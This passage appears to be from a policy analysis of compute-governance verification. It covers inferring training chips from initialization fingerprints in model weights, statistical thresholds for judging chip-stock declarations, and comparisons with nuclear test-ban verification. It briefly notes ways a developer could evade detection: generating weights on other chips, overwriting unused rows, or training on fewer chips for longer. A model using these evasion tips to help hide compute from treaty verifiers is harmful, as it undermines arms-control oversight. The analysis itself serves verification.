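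Before training begins, software fills the model with pseudorandom numbers generated from a short number called the seed. The same seed always produces the same sequences. The chip divides the job among many parallel threads, and each thread writes its own sequence into regularly spaced positions. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) repeats the report's simplified example, in which the first thread fills positions 1, 49 and 97 when there are 48 threads, but positions 1, 41 and 81 when there are 40.

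The number of threads depends on the number of cores in the chip. Nvidia calls these cores streaming multiprocessors. For a large model, the software uses 2,048 threads per core.

| Chips | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

Training overwrites most of the starting values but not all. A model has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and if a token never occurs in the training data, its row can stay almost unchanged. Other weights keep a faint statistical resemblance to their starting values. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for the one that best reproduced these traces, then tested it on weights he had kept out of the search.

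Chance does not plausibly explain the matches. Unemployment Labs calculates that the best accidental match in a search of that size would reach about 8 standard deviations, while the strongest evidence for each of the six models ranges from 49 to 1,385. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* describes the physical tests. A B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit. An H100 reproduced the surviving values of DeepSeek-V3, and neither chip could reproduce the other model's rows. A rented GB200 reproduced all 13 rows that DePue tested from Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

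AMD's MI300X has 304 compute units, and if an operator activates only 148 or 152 of them, it produces the same layouts as an Nvidia Blackwell chip. In V4-Flash, small differences in arithmetic distinguish the two makers. Of the 377 values where their results differ, 363 match Nvidia and none match AMD. The test was inconclusive for the other five models, but DePue considers AMD very unlikely because someone would have had to configure a whole cluster in this odd way.

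### Twenty-four correct readings

Unemployment Labs checked the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the reading agreed with the disclosure every time. By the formula above, 24 successes out of 24 give

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) = 11.7%

A method that is wrong about 12% of the time would still have a 5% chance of getting all 24 readings right. The bit-for-bit matches suggest that the true error rate is far lower, but 24 readings alone are too few to show that.

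The bound also assumes that the 24 cases are independent and resemble the disputed ones. Models from the same developer often share software, so a mistake that affects one might affect them all. Misreading a Hopper model as Blackwell is the error that would harm an honest developer, and only the disclosed Hopper models test for it. If there were 12 of them, the bound on this error would be 22%. The developers who disclosed their hardware also had no reason to disguise it. A developer who knew about the method could generate the starting weights on a different chip, or overwrite the unused rows before release.

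Outside confirmation is still limited. According to the Vietnamese news site Soha, DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently checked the results, but he doesn't name the researchers. Soha also cites an analysis that found the public code covered five sets of weights and omitted DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro. The analysis also found that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. Kasanmascheff instead writes that DePue offers the scripts and test outputs to reviewers on request. A separate paper, *SeedPrints*, makes the basic premise more credible. It uses biases from random initialization as lasting, seed-specific identifiers of language models, but doesn't test whether the weights reveal the type of chip.

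All 24 readings concern the type of chip, not how many there were. Knowing the type helps a verifier because it fixes the rated peak and narrows the possible number formats. It can also directly contradict a declaration, as when a developer that lists only H100s releases a model with a Blackwell pattern. But a single Blackwell chip could have created the starting weights, so the pattern would look the same whether the developer had one or 10,000.

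### Initialization and training

Turning the chip type into a chip count requires assuming that the chips that created the starting weights also did the training. Unemployment Labs says the fingerprint supports this inference but doesn't prove it. A developer can create the weights on one cluster and move them to another, or use several kinds of chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* mentions a Reuters report that Huawei's Ascend chips did some of the training for DeepSeek's V4. If they did 40% of V4-Pro's operations, the number of Blackwell chips needed would fall by 40%.

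Later models can also inherit a fingerprint. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be the same model with further training, which is why DePue's six Blackwell models count as only five runs. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code combines weights from the Hopper period with a small part that matches the B200 or B300. A verifier who assigned all of that model's training compute to one chip generation would probably be wrong.

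Some press coverage drops this distinction. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* first reports that the study found the models "were trained using" Blackwell chips, although it later adds that the findings don't show that they were trained entirely on Nvidia hardware. Unemployment Labs also says that its findings don't establish where the chips were, how the companies accessed them, or whether anyone violated export controls. The companies could, for example, have rented Blackwell systems in other countries. US officials had already alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot were using Blackwell chips, but published no technical evidence.

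### Where the Blackwell counts come from

Unemployment Labs uses the same division as the chip-count equation. It estimates training compute as 6 × active parameters × tokens, then divides by the chips' throughput at 35% utilization and by a run length of two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash. The table's last two columns are calculated from Unemployment Labs' ranges.

| Model | Best estimate | Range | Error factor of the range | Error in F needed to produce it |
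|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 | 4.2 | 3.7× |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 | 2.8 | 2.3× |
| Kimi K3 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 | 2.8 | 2.3× |
| MiniMax-M3 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 | 3.2 | 2.6× |
| Ling-3.1-flash (Ant Group) | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 | 4.0 | 3.5× |

The best estimates mostly reflect the assumed run length. For Kimi K3, 2,000 chips for three months and 3,000 chips for two months both come to 6,000 chip-months. Both estimates for Ling-3.1-flash come to 3,300 chip-months, and the other three agree less exactly. The K3 estimates therefore appear to come from one compute figure at one utilization, divided by two possible durations. With a Blackwell BF16 peak of about 2.25e15 FLOP per second, that compute figure would be about 1.2e25 FLOP.

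The wider ranges must include other errors. V4-Flash has the narrowest assumption about run length but the widest range, so most of its uncertainty has to come from somewhere else. Unemployment Labs labels the column simply "Range". K3's range of 1,000 to 8,000 extends a factor of 2.8 either side of its geometric center, and the running example's inputs can reproduce that factor in two quite different ways:

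- It could be a 90% interval. Utilization, precision and run length give a combined σ of 0.38, and adding an F known within 2.3× raises this to 0.63. The error factor is then 2.8.
- It could be a product of worst cases with no error in F at all. Multiplying the error factors for utilization (1.29), precision (1.39) and run length (1.58) also gives 2.8.

A range this wide contains the true count about 99% of the time if F is exact, and about 83% of the time if F is known only within 3×. Both percentages use the example's input ranges, which missed Beam badly, and they leave out the chance that other chips did part of the training. Blackwell chips also support 4-bit arithmetic, so the precision factor is less certain than for an H100. A verifier therefore shouldn't be 95% confident that the true count is at least 1,000 chips.

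The report doesn't claim that much either. According to The Vanguard, its authors are not confident in the counts, which rest on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the weights, and they revised the report on November 12. Published figures already differ. Fakti's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets* gives about 4,500 chips for Kimi K3, 3,000 for V4-Pro and 12,000 for all five runs, whereas the best estimates in the table add up to between 6,600 and 9,250. Financial Express puts the cost of some of the clusters at $200 million to $300 million, and Unemployment Labs puts the largest at $150 million to $200 million. At $70,000 per chip, the higher prices match the higher counts, so the two sets of figures are probably versions of the same calculation. The two counts for K3 differ by a factor of almost two, though both fall within the range given for it.

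Adding up the chips used in the five runs doesn't give the total stock of chips. The sum would count a cluster twice if two developers had rented it at different times. It also leaves out chips that the developers used only for other work.

### Was the DeepSeek-V3 estimate blind?

Only one case tests the chip counts themselves. Unemployment Labs says that the same arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. The match would be a good result if the estimate had been made without DeepSeek's hardware figures.

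The estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 chips very likely used DeepSeek's disclosed training duration or something close to it. At 35% of the H800's BF16 peak, V3's 3.3e24 FLOP takes about 110,000 chip-days. Over the two to three months that Unemployment Labs assumes for most of the Blackwell runs, that would be 1,200 to 1,800 chips. Getting 2,000 to 2,500 requires a run of 44 to 55 days, and the real one lasted 57. The assumed utilization of 35% is also close to the 33% calculated from V3's own figures.

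The duration and utilization were both near their true values, so the calculation could hardly have produced a very different count. The agreement confirms that the formula for F works when a developer publishes its parameter and token counts. It is little evidence that the estimates for the Blackwell runs are accurate, because their durations and utilization are assumptions. Using the standard duration of two to three months would have made the estimate for V3 somewhat too low, as in the blind version above.

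## Setting the threshold: false accusations and missed violations

To test a declaration, a verifier assumes that it is true (the null hypothesis) and works out how often a mismatch as large as the observed one would then occur. A truthful declarer may have used a few of its chips for the run or all of them. The more it used, the higher the mismatch ratio R is likely to be, so the truthful declarer most at risk of a false accusation is one whose run needed its entire stock. For this declarer "at the limit", the true required count N equals the declared stock S, and R differs from 1 only because the verifier's estimate is wrong. A threshold that gives this declarer an acceptable false-accusation rate gives every other truthful declarer a lower one.

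The null hypothesis leaves out honest developers that rented extra chips for the run. They produce the same R as developers that hid chips, so no threshold on R can separate the two groups.

### The exclusion rule

For a declarer at the limit, ln R follows a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation equal to the total σ of the chip-count estimate. Let α be the false-accusation rate that the verifier will accept, and let z be the point on a standard bell curve with a share α of the curve above it. The verifier excludes the declaration, at one-sided confidence 1 − α, when

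R > exp(z × σ)

For α = 5%, z is 1.645. If the verifier knows F within 3×, σ is 0.77 and the threshold is about 3.5. The running example has R = 4, so the verifier excludes the declared 8,000 chips. If the verifier knows F only within 10×, σ is 1.45 and the threshold rises to about 10.9. An R of 4 is then far below the threshold, and the verifier could exclude the declaration only if the central estimate exceeded about 87,000 chips. If the verifier knows F only within 31×, the threshold is 33.

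This rule is equivalent to checking whether S lies below the low end of the 90% interval, because that end is the central estimate divided by the same factor, exp(1.645σ). The 90% interval gives 95% confidence because only the 5% of probability below its low end could clear the declarer. A true count above the high end would contradict the declaration even more strongly. OIML's guide to deciding whether a measured item meets a specification, JCGM 106 (2012), gives a more general version. If an interval with coverage probability p lies entirely on one side of a limit, the true value is on that side with probability at least p.

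In the example, given what the verifier found, the chance that 8,000 chips were enough for this model is about 4%. About 4% of truthful declarers at the limit would also produce an R of 4 or more. The two figures match because the errors are symmetrical in logarithms and the verifier used no other information about the declarer. If the verifier had independent reasons to trust or distrust the declaration, only the first figure would change.

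### False-accusation rates

One formula gives both error rates. Let m be the number of chips the run really needed, divided by the declared stock. Then the probability that R exceeds a threshold t is

P(R > t) = Φ((ln m − ln t) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A declarer at the limit has m = 1. With a threshold of 3 and σ = 0.77, the value in the brackets is −1.43, and the verifier accuses about 8% of such declarers.

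| Threshold | F within 3× (σ = 0.77) | F within 10× (σ = 1.45) | F within 31× (σ = 2.13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 18% | 32% | 37% |
| 3 | 8% | 22% | 30% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 13% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6% | 14% |
| 30 | under 0.001% | 0.9% | 6% |

If a treaty fixed the threshold at three, the false-accusation rate would therefore be 8% or 30% depending on how well the verifier could estimate F, and that may differ between models. An agreement should instead fix the false-accusation rate and calculate the threshold from σ.

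Setting the threshold at 1 means accusing the declarer whenever the central estimate is above the declared stock. OIML calls this simple acceptance and warns that the chance of a wrong decision can reach 50% near the limit. People who use the rule usually check first that the uncertainty is small enough for the purpose. In one example from legal metrology, inspectors may apply the rule only if the uncertainty is at most a third of the permitted error. *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the United Kingdom's accreditation body, UKAS, also requires the laboratories it oversees to account for uncertainty, directly or indirectly. A chip count with an error factor of 3.5 is far too imprecise for simple acceptance.

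### Declarers with chips to spare

The rates in the table are upper bounds because most developers don't put all of their chips into one run. Likewise, OIML notes that inspectors have fewer chances to make a wrong decision when a factory rarely makes items close to the limit.

A truthful declarer that used half of its stock has m = 0.5. The table shows how much this lowers its risk of false accusation when the verifier sets each threshold for a 5% false-accusation rate at the limit.

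| | F within 3× | F within 10× | F within 31× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 3.5 | 10.9 | 33 |
| Run used the entire stock | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Run used half the stock | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.4% |

Spare chips protect the declarer less from false accusation when the estimate of F is poor, because using half the stock gives a margin of only a factor of two, which is then small compared with the other errors. At a fixed threshold of 3, using half the stock reduces the false accusation rate from 8% to 1% if F is known within 3×, but only from 22% to 11% if F is known within 10×.

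Lowering the threshold on the assumption that nobody uses every chip would be risky. A developer under a binding cap has good reason to put nearly all of its chips into its most important run, so the agreement itself could push truthful declarers toward the limit. The verifier also can't easily check what share of its chips a developer used for a given run. A false-accusation rate that holds at the limit doesn't depend on knowing that share.

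### How large a lie the verifier can catch

If a developer understates its stock by a factor of k and uses all of its chips for the run, then m = k. The next table gives the detection probability at the three thresholds above, so in every column the verifier accuses 5% of truthful declarers at the limit.

| True stock divided by declared stock | F within 3× | F within 10× | F within 31× |
|---|---|---|---|
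| 1.5 | 13% | 9% | 7% |
| 2 | 23% | 12% | 9% |
| 5 | 68% | 30% | 19% |
| 10 | 91% | 48% | 29% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 85% | 57% |

If China declared everything except its smuggled chips, the understatement would be roughly that in the first row, by Epoch AI's median estimate. A single comparison would catch it at most 13% of the time, not much more often than the verifier accuses truthful declarers. In the running example, a developer that has 32,000 chips and declares 8,000 would be caught 56% of the time if F is known within 3×, and 25% of the time if F is known within 10×.

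A verifier might want to know the smallest understatement that it would catch 90% of the time while holding false accusations to 5%. The threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations above a truthful declarer at the limit. For 90% detection, the false declarer must be a further 1.282 standard deviations above the threshold. Adding the two gives

k = exp((1.645 + 1.282) × σ) = exp(2.93σ)

| F known within | Smallest understatement caught 90% of the time | True stock, if 8,000 chips are declared |
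|---|---|---|
| 3× | about 9-fold | 75,000 |
| 10× | about 70-fold | 560,000 |
| 31× | about 500-fold | 4.1 million |

The last of these numbers is about twice the total chip stock that Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies for all of China, so a Speculative estimate of F can't reliably expose a developer that declares 8,000 chips, however many it has hidden.

Better estimates of F help a lot, but other uncertainties limit what the verifier can detect. To catch the example's fourfold understatement 90% of the time, the verifier would have to know F within about 1.6×. Even if it knew F exactly, it could catch only understatements of about threefold or more, because utilization, precision and run length would still be uncertain. To catch a 1.5-fold understatement, it would have to estimate the whole chip count within a factor of about 1.26, and in the example utilization alone contributes more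 error than that.

The detection probabilities also assume that the declarer used all of its hidden chips for the run. If it understated its stock tenfold but trained on only a third of the true total, m is 3.3, and the detection probability with F known within 3× drops from 91% to 47%. A declarer that knows the threshold could deliberately lower its chance of detection by training on fewer chips for longer. The delay may be useful to the verifier even when no accusation follows.

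### Guard bands and the two parties' risks

Metrologists face this problem whenever they measure something close to a legal or commercial limit. OIML distinguishes the tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. The range between them is the guard band. In the running example, the tolerance limit is 8,000 chips and, with F known within 3×, the acceptance limit is about 28,000.

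The inspector can put the guard band on either side of the limit. The exclusion rule places the acceptance limit beyond the tolerance limit, which is called guarded rejection. OIML describes this as common when inspectors want clear evidence of a violation before they act. Its example is a police radar with a relative standard uncertainty of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue a ticket only if the radar reads 107 km/h or more. To be equally sure of a violation in the chip-count example, the inspector would need a central estimate of about 85,000 chips against a declaration of 8,000.

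Guarded acceptance places the acceptance limit inside the tolerance limit, so an item passes only if measurement shows that it conforms. If a verifier wanted 95% confidence that 8,000 chips were enough, it would accept the declaration only when the central estimate was below about 2,300. A truthful declarer whose run needed its whole stock would fail that test 95% of the time. Passing would also prove little, because a developer can hide chips that it didn't use for this model. Guarded acceptance suits a manufacturer that can scrap doubtful parts cheaply, but it would leave most developers unable to defend their chip declarations.

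OIML calls the chance of rejecting a good item the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk, after the party each error usually harms. For chip declarations, the producer's risk corresponds to the false-accusation rate and falls on the declarer, while the consumer's risk corresponds to missed violations and falls on the other parties to the agreement.

Moving the acceptance limit always lowers one risk and raises the other. In an example about ball bearings, 4.2% of a factory's output exceeds the permitted error of 2 micrometers. To keep bad bearings that pass inspection to at most 0.1% of production, the manufacturer lowers the acceptance limit to 1.7 micrometers. Good bearings that fail inspection then make up about 7.5% of production. This table shows the corresponding choices for a chip count, with F known within 3×.

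| Threshold | Truthful declarers accused, at the limit | Caught at 2× | Caught at 5× | Caught at 10× | Caught at 50× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 82% | 98% | 99.9% | nearly all |
| 2 | 18% | 50% | 88% | 98% | nearly all |
| 3 | 8% | 30% | 75% | 94% | nearly all |
| 5 | 1.8% | 12% | 50% | 82% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 50% | 98% |
| 30 | under 0.001% | 0.02% | 1% | 8% | 75% |

Whatever the threshold, an understatement equal to it is caught half the time. Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 spares about 6 of every 100 truthful declarers at the limit from a false accusation, but misses about 25 more of every 100 fivefold understatements. The better choice depends on how harmful each error is and how common false declarations are, which the metrology can't determine. OIML likewise treats the choice as a business or policy decision.

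The verifier can report some results as neither accusations nor acquittals. Eurachem's *Use of uncertainty information in compliance assessment* (2021), a guide for analytical chemists, includes rules that allow a conditional or inconclusive result. An R between 1 and the threshold fits that description well, because the central estimate contradicts the declaration but not by enough to exclude it. Calling the declaration "verified" in that case would be misleading.

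### Why the guard band has to be a factor

Inspectors usually express a guard band as an amount added to the limit. This works for a radar gun with 2% uncertainty but fails when the uncertainty is large. Eurachem's *Use of uncertainty in compliance* (2026) gives the example of a banned substance with a limit of 2 nanograms per gram. The relative standard uncertainty is 35%, and the laboratory wants at least 95% confidence before it rejects a sample. It rejects samples measured at 3.2 or more if it assumes a normal distribution, and at 3.6 or more if it assumes a lognormal one. A sample measured at 3.3 would therefore be rejected only under the normal assumption.

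The chip count is more uncertain than this, so the choice between normal and lognormal errors matters more. Suppose a verifier treated σ = 0.77 as a relative uncertainty of 77% and added 1.645 times that to the declared stock. Its threshold would be about 2.3 times the declared stock instead of 3.5 times. If the errors are lognormal, it would accuse 14% of truthful declarers at the limit while believing that it accused 5%.

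### How strict should the threshold be?

Other fields that accuse people on the basis of uncertain measurements accept very different rates of false accusation. *Delta9-THC determination by the EU official method*, a study of hemp testing, sets its guard band at 1.65 standard uncertainties, for a false-rejection risk of 5%. It describes the resulting 95% confidence as "beyond reasonable doubt", though most people would probably not use that phrase for a procedure that could condemn one innocent grower in twenty. OIML also uses 95% in an example about nandrolone, a banned growth promoter in livestock, but there a high reading only marks the sample as suspect and leads to a second test to confirm the result.

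Sports authorities require much stronger evidence before accusing an athlete. *Statistical methodology for age-adjustment of the GH-2000 score detecting growth hormone misuse* describes a blood test whose limit is set for a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. This puts the limit 3.72 standard deviations above the average score, plus a further margin. The next table applies each standard to the chip count.

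| False-accusation rate at the limit | Comparable practice | Threshold, F within 3× | F within 10× | F within 31× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | hemp testing, nandrolone screening | 3.5 | 10.9 | 33 |
| 1% | | 6.0 | 29 | 143 |
| 0.1% | speeding tickets | 10.7 | 88 | 730 |
| 0.01% | growth-hormone testing | 17 | 220 | 2,800 |

The example's R of 4 meets only the weakest of these standards, and only with the best class of FLOP estimate. At a 1% false-accusation rate, the smallest understatement that the verifier would catch 90% of the time rises from 9-fold to 16-fold, and at the anti-doping rate it is 46-fold. A verifier that adopted the anti-doping rate would almost never accuse anyone falsely, but it would miss nearly every plausible violation. A 5% threshold is easier to defend if crossing it only leads to questions, as in the nandrolone example.

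These rates are for a single comparison. A truthful developer that releases ten models, each of which needed the whole stock, faces ten comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false accusation and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false accusation is 40%. To hold that total to 5% with F known within 3×, the verifier would need a threshold of about 7.2 for each model. Some errors will be common to all ten comparisons, so the total is probably somewhat below 40%.

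### When σ is too small

The exclusion rule keeps its promised false-accusation rate only if σ is right. Suppose the verifier believes that it knows F within 3×, sets the threshold at 3.5, and expects to accuse 5% of truthful declarers at the limit. If it really knows F only within 10×, the actual rate is 19%. In general, a verifier that assumes σ_a when the truth is σ_t has an actual rate of

1 − Φ(z × σ_a / σ_t)

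A stricter threshold doesn't remove the problem. In this table, the verifier sets every threshold with σ = 0.77.

| Intended rate | Threshold | Actual rate if σ is 0.94 | If σ is 1.45 | If σ is 2.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 | 9% | 19% | 28% |
| 1% | 6.0 | 3% | 11% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 10.7 | 0.6% | 5% | 13% |
| 0.01% | 17 | 0.1% | 2.5% | 9% |

The 0.94 column shows a mild error, in which the 3× interval for F contains the true value 80% of the time instead of 90%. Even this error nearly doubles the false-accusation rate at the 5% threshold. Very small stated rates are the least trustworthy. If σ is really 1.45, a verifier that intended to match the anti-doping standard would accuse about 1 in 40 truthful declarers at the limit, almost 250 times the rate it claimed.

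If the verifier instead overestimates its uncertainty, it makes fewer false accusations but misses more violations. Suppose it assumes 10× when it knows F within 3×. It then uses a threshold of 10.9 and accuses only 0.1% of truthful declarers at the limit, but it catches just 46% of tenfold understatements, when it could have caught 91% by assuming 3×.

Past scientific measurements suggest that overconfidence is common. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2017) analyzed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, nuclear and particle physics, chemistry and toxicology. Disagreements of five standard deviations were up to 100,000 times more frequent than the stated uncertainties would suggest. The differences fitted heavy-tailed t-distributions, often close to the Cauchy distribution, which has no finite standard deviation.

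Heavy tails of this kind would hardly affect a 5% threshold if the verifier's 90% interval were right, because the interval fixes the chance of an error that large. At stricter thresholds, they would raise the false-accusation rate far above the intended one. The anti-doping threshold of 17 is meant to give a rate of 0.01%, but the actual rate would be about 0.6% under a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and about 2% under a Cauchy distribution. Bailey studied laboratory and clinical measurements, not estimates of training compute, but it would be surprising if a young method with few known answers to check against had better error estimates than physics.

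A verifier that has estimated σ from a few back-tests should raise its threshold to allow for the small sample. In OIML's nandrolone example, the laboratory measured its error on ten samples, so it uses a t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 1.83. If the σ of 0.77 had come from ten training runs, the same correction would raise the chip-count threshold from 3.5 to 4.1, and the verifier could no longer exclude the 8,000 declared chips. With only four runs, as in the back-test above, the threshold would be about 6. The growth-hormone test's limit for one pair of assays is based on 947 scores, yet it still includes an added margin of 0.19 for sampling uncertainty, compared with a standard deviation of 1.24.

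### Bias has the same effect as a lie

A wide enough σ can cover random errors, but an estimate that is consistently too high needs a correction. OIML's guide assumes that the measurer has already corrected for every known systematic error that matters, but this may well not be true for chip counts.

If the verifier overestimates N by a factor of b, a truthful declarer at the limit has the same distribution of R as a declarer that understated its stock by a factor of b. With a threshold of 3.5 and σ = 0.77, a bias of 2 raises the false-accusation rate from 5% to 23%. A bias of 4, which could result from reference models 16 months out of date, raises it to 56%, which is also the probability of catching a real fourfold understatement.

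Smaller biases can come from how operations are counted. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a training run of 1e25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5e25, because they repeated some calculations to save memory. The chip-count equation's definition of utilization already excludes these repeated operations. A verifier that used the larger figure as F would therefore overestimate the number of chips by half, and its false-accusation rate at the limit would be 13%.

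In the four back-tested runs, by contrast, the verifier's central estimates were all too low. If the estimates are typically half the true count, the false-accusation rate falls to 0.5%, and the chance of catching a tenfold understatement falls from 91% to 68%. Four runs are too few to justify correcting for such a bias.

### When the declared stock is uncertain

OIML treats the tolerance limit as a fixed number, like a speed limit, but a declared chip stock can be less definite. An honest declarer may have miscounted, chips may have arrived or broken down during the run, and converting a mixed stock into H100-class chips involves judgment.

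If the error in S is lognormal and independent of the error in N, the verifier can add its variance to the others:

R > exp(z × √(σ_N² + σ_S²))

Here σ_N is the σ of the chip count and σ_S is the σ of the declared stock. The table gives the thresholds for a 5% false-accusation rate.

| Declared stock known within | Threshold, F within 3× | Threshold, F within 10× |
|---|---|---|
| exactly | 3.5 | 10.9 |
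| 1.5× | 3.8 | 11.2 |
| 2× | 4.2 | 12.0 |

In the example, the verifier can still exclude the declaration if the stock is uncertain by up to about 1.7×. If F is known only to within 10×, the uncertainty in S makes little difference because the error in F is much larger.

Widening σ is appropriate only when S could be wrong in either direction. Some errors can only make the true computing capacity larger than the declared one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to enforce AI agreements, points out that an agreement has to specify which types of chip it covers. The review deals with specialized AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors could also produce violations. If an agreement covered only specialized AI chips, a truthful declarer could own other useful hardware that it didn't have to list.

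The verifier should add a generous estimate of such hardware to S before calculating R. In the example, about 1,000 additional H100-equivalents would raise the stock to 9,000, the low end of the 90% interval, and the exclusion would no longer hold. If the agreement lets a declarer state its stock as a range, the verifier should use the top of that range for the same reason.

Errors in the declaration's scope also affect what an exclusion means. Baker and colleagues separate the search for undeclared clusters from the search for undeclared uses of declared ones. An R above the threshold is evidence only of undeclared clusters, and only if the verifier has counted everything the declarer was allowed to leave off the list.

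## How nuclear verification handled wide error bars

Nuclear inspectors compared uncertain physical estimates with treaty limits decades before anyone proposed counting AI chips. During the Cold War, the United States used seismic waves to estimate the size of Soviet nuclear tests and check compliance with a 150-kiloton limit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still checks whether plutonium or uranium has gone missing from plants whose contents can't be measured exactly. Both kinds of check have produced discrepancies that looked like violations but probably had innocent explanations.

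### Estimating a yield from far away

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, bans underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. Yield is explosive energy, and one kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The limit applied from March 1976, but no foreign team measured an explosion at the Soviet test site until 1988, so American officials had to rely mostly on seismometers thousands of kilometers away.

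The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for the US Congress, explains how they did it. Each station records the P wave, a compression wave that travels through the deep Earth and arrives first. Its magnitude is

m = log₁₀(A / t) + distance correction

where A is the height of the wave in nanometers and t is the duration of one cycle in seconds. Seismologists average the magnitude over many stations and convert it to a yield, using a line fitted to explosions of known size. For part of the main Soviet test site, at Shagan River in Kazakhstan, Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, gives the line as

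m = 4.483 + 0.787 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A test of 150 kilotons therefore has a magnitude of about 6.20. Magnitude is logarithmic, so a small error in it becomes a large error in the yield. An error of 0.1 changes the yield by a factor of 10^(0.1/0.787), or 1.34.

### Hot rock and cold rock

The United States had fitted its line to its own tests in Nevada and some French ones, because it didn't know the true yields of most Soviet tests. The rock deep below Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy, whereas the old, cold rock below Kazakhstan transmits it well. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore registers 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units higher than the same explosion in Nevada. With Sykes's slope, a difference of 0.35 multiplies the estimated yield by 2.8, so a 150-kiloton Soviet test would look like one of about 420 kilotons.

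More data could not remove this error. Seismologists did reduce the random errors by combining three measurements: the P wave, a wave that travels through the Earth's crust (the Lg wave), and the seismic moment, which they calculate from surface waves. In Nevada, each method on its own was accurate to within a factor of 1.45, 1.74 and 2.13 respectively, at 95% confidence. These factors correspond to log-standard deviations σ of 0.19, 0.28 and 0.39. If the errors are independent, the best weighted average has

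1/σ² = 1/0.19² + 1/0.28² + 1/0.39²

This gives a σ of about 0.15, or a factor of 1.33, the accuracy researchers reported for the combined method in Nevada. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the same method to be less accurate at the Soviet site, with a factor of 1.5 to 1.6, because the correction for the geology was itself uncertain.

Seismologists could still estimate the correction without visiting the site. Surface waves mostly bypass the hot rock, so comparing them with P waves shows how much energy the P waves have lost. Heat flow and electrical conductivity in the western United States also indicated hot rock below. Over about a decade, government panels repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and the government increased it several times.

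### What a factor of two meant

Officials usually described the uncertainty in Soviet yields as a factor of two. By the seismologists' convention, this meant that the true yield had a 95% chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. The error factors for chip counts describe 90% intervals, and the equivalent 90% factor for yields is about 1.8. Even before calibration, σ for yields was therefore about 0.35, less than half the 0.77 for a chip count with F known within 3×.

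The table applies the exclusion rule for chip counts to the test ban. The third column gives the reading that a test at exactly 150 kilotons would exceed 5% of the time. The last column gives the true yield at which a test would exceed that reading 90% of the time.

| Uncertainty at 95% confidence | σ | Reading needed for an accusation | True yield caught 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| factor of 2 | 0.35 | 268 kilotons | 422 kilotons |
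| factor of 1.5 | 0.21 | 211 kilotons | 275 kilotons |
| factor of 1.3 | 0.13 | 187 kilotons | 222 kilotons |

The Office of Technology Assessment concludes that a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons would indicate a likely violation. It bases this range on a comparison with speeding tickets, which police give at 65 miles per hour in a 55 zone but not at 58.7. That standard is reasonable if the uncertainty is a factor of 1.3, since it would flag 4 to 9% of tests at the limit as likely violations. With a factor of two, it would flag 25 to 30% of them. The comparison with traffic police hides this difference, because a radar gun is much more accurate than an uncalibrated yield estimate.

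The Defense Department made a different mistake in Senate hearings in 1987. It said that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have a yield as high as 300, which made a test at twice the limit sound easy to hide. But a 300-kiloton test had less than 1 chance in 40 of being estimated at 150 or lower. The Office of Technology Assessment adds that two such tests would both be estimated that low only about 1 time in 1,600, and three only 1 time in 64,000.

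Those last two figures are too optimistic for the period before calibration. Multiplying the chances assumes that the errors are independent, but the same report attributes most of the uncertainty near 150 kilotons to the unknown correction for the site. If that correction were too large, every reading would be too low. If it accounted for all the uncertainty, the second and third tests would escape detection whenever the first did, and the chance of all of them escaping would stay at 1 in 40. Estimates for several AI models from one developer can share an error in the same way.

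The standard of acceptable accuracy also changed. In 1974, American officials considered a factor of two at 90% confidence good enough. "A factor of two" later referred to 95% confidence, which is a stricter requirement. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted a factor of 1.3, and many people believed it had chosen that figure because its preferred on-site method, CORRTEX, could achieve it. An agreement on chips could avoid this kind of dispute by specifying the required accuracy and confidence level in its text.

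### Accusations of cheating

President Reagan formally accused the Soviet Union in January 1984, in a report to Congress that found "a number of tests" to be a "likely violation" of the treaty (summary in Reagan Library, 1984). That finding also described the evidence as ambiguous and said the government had been unable to reach a definitive conclusion. The administration repeated the charge in 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985) and 1987.

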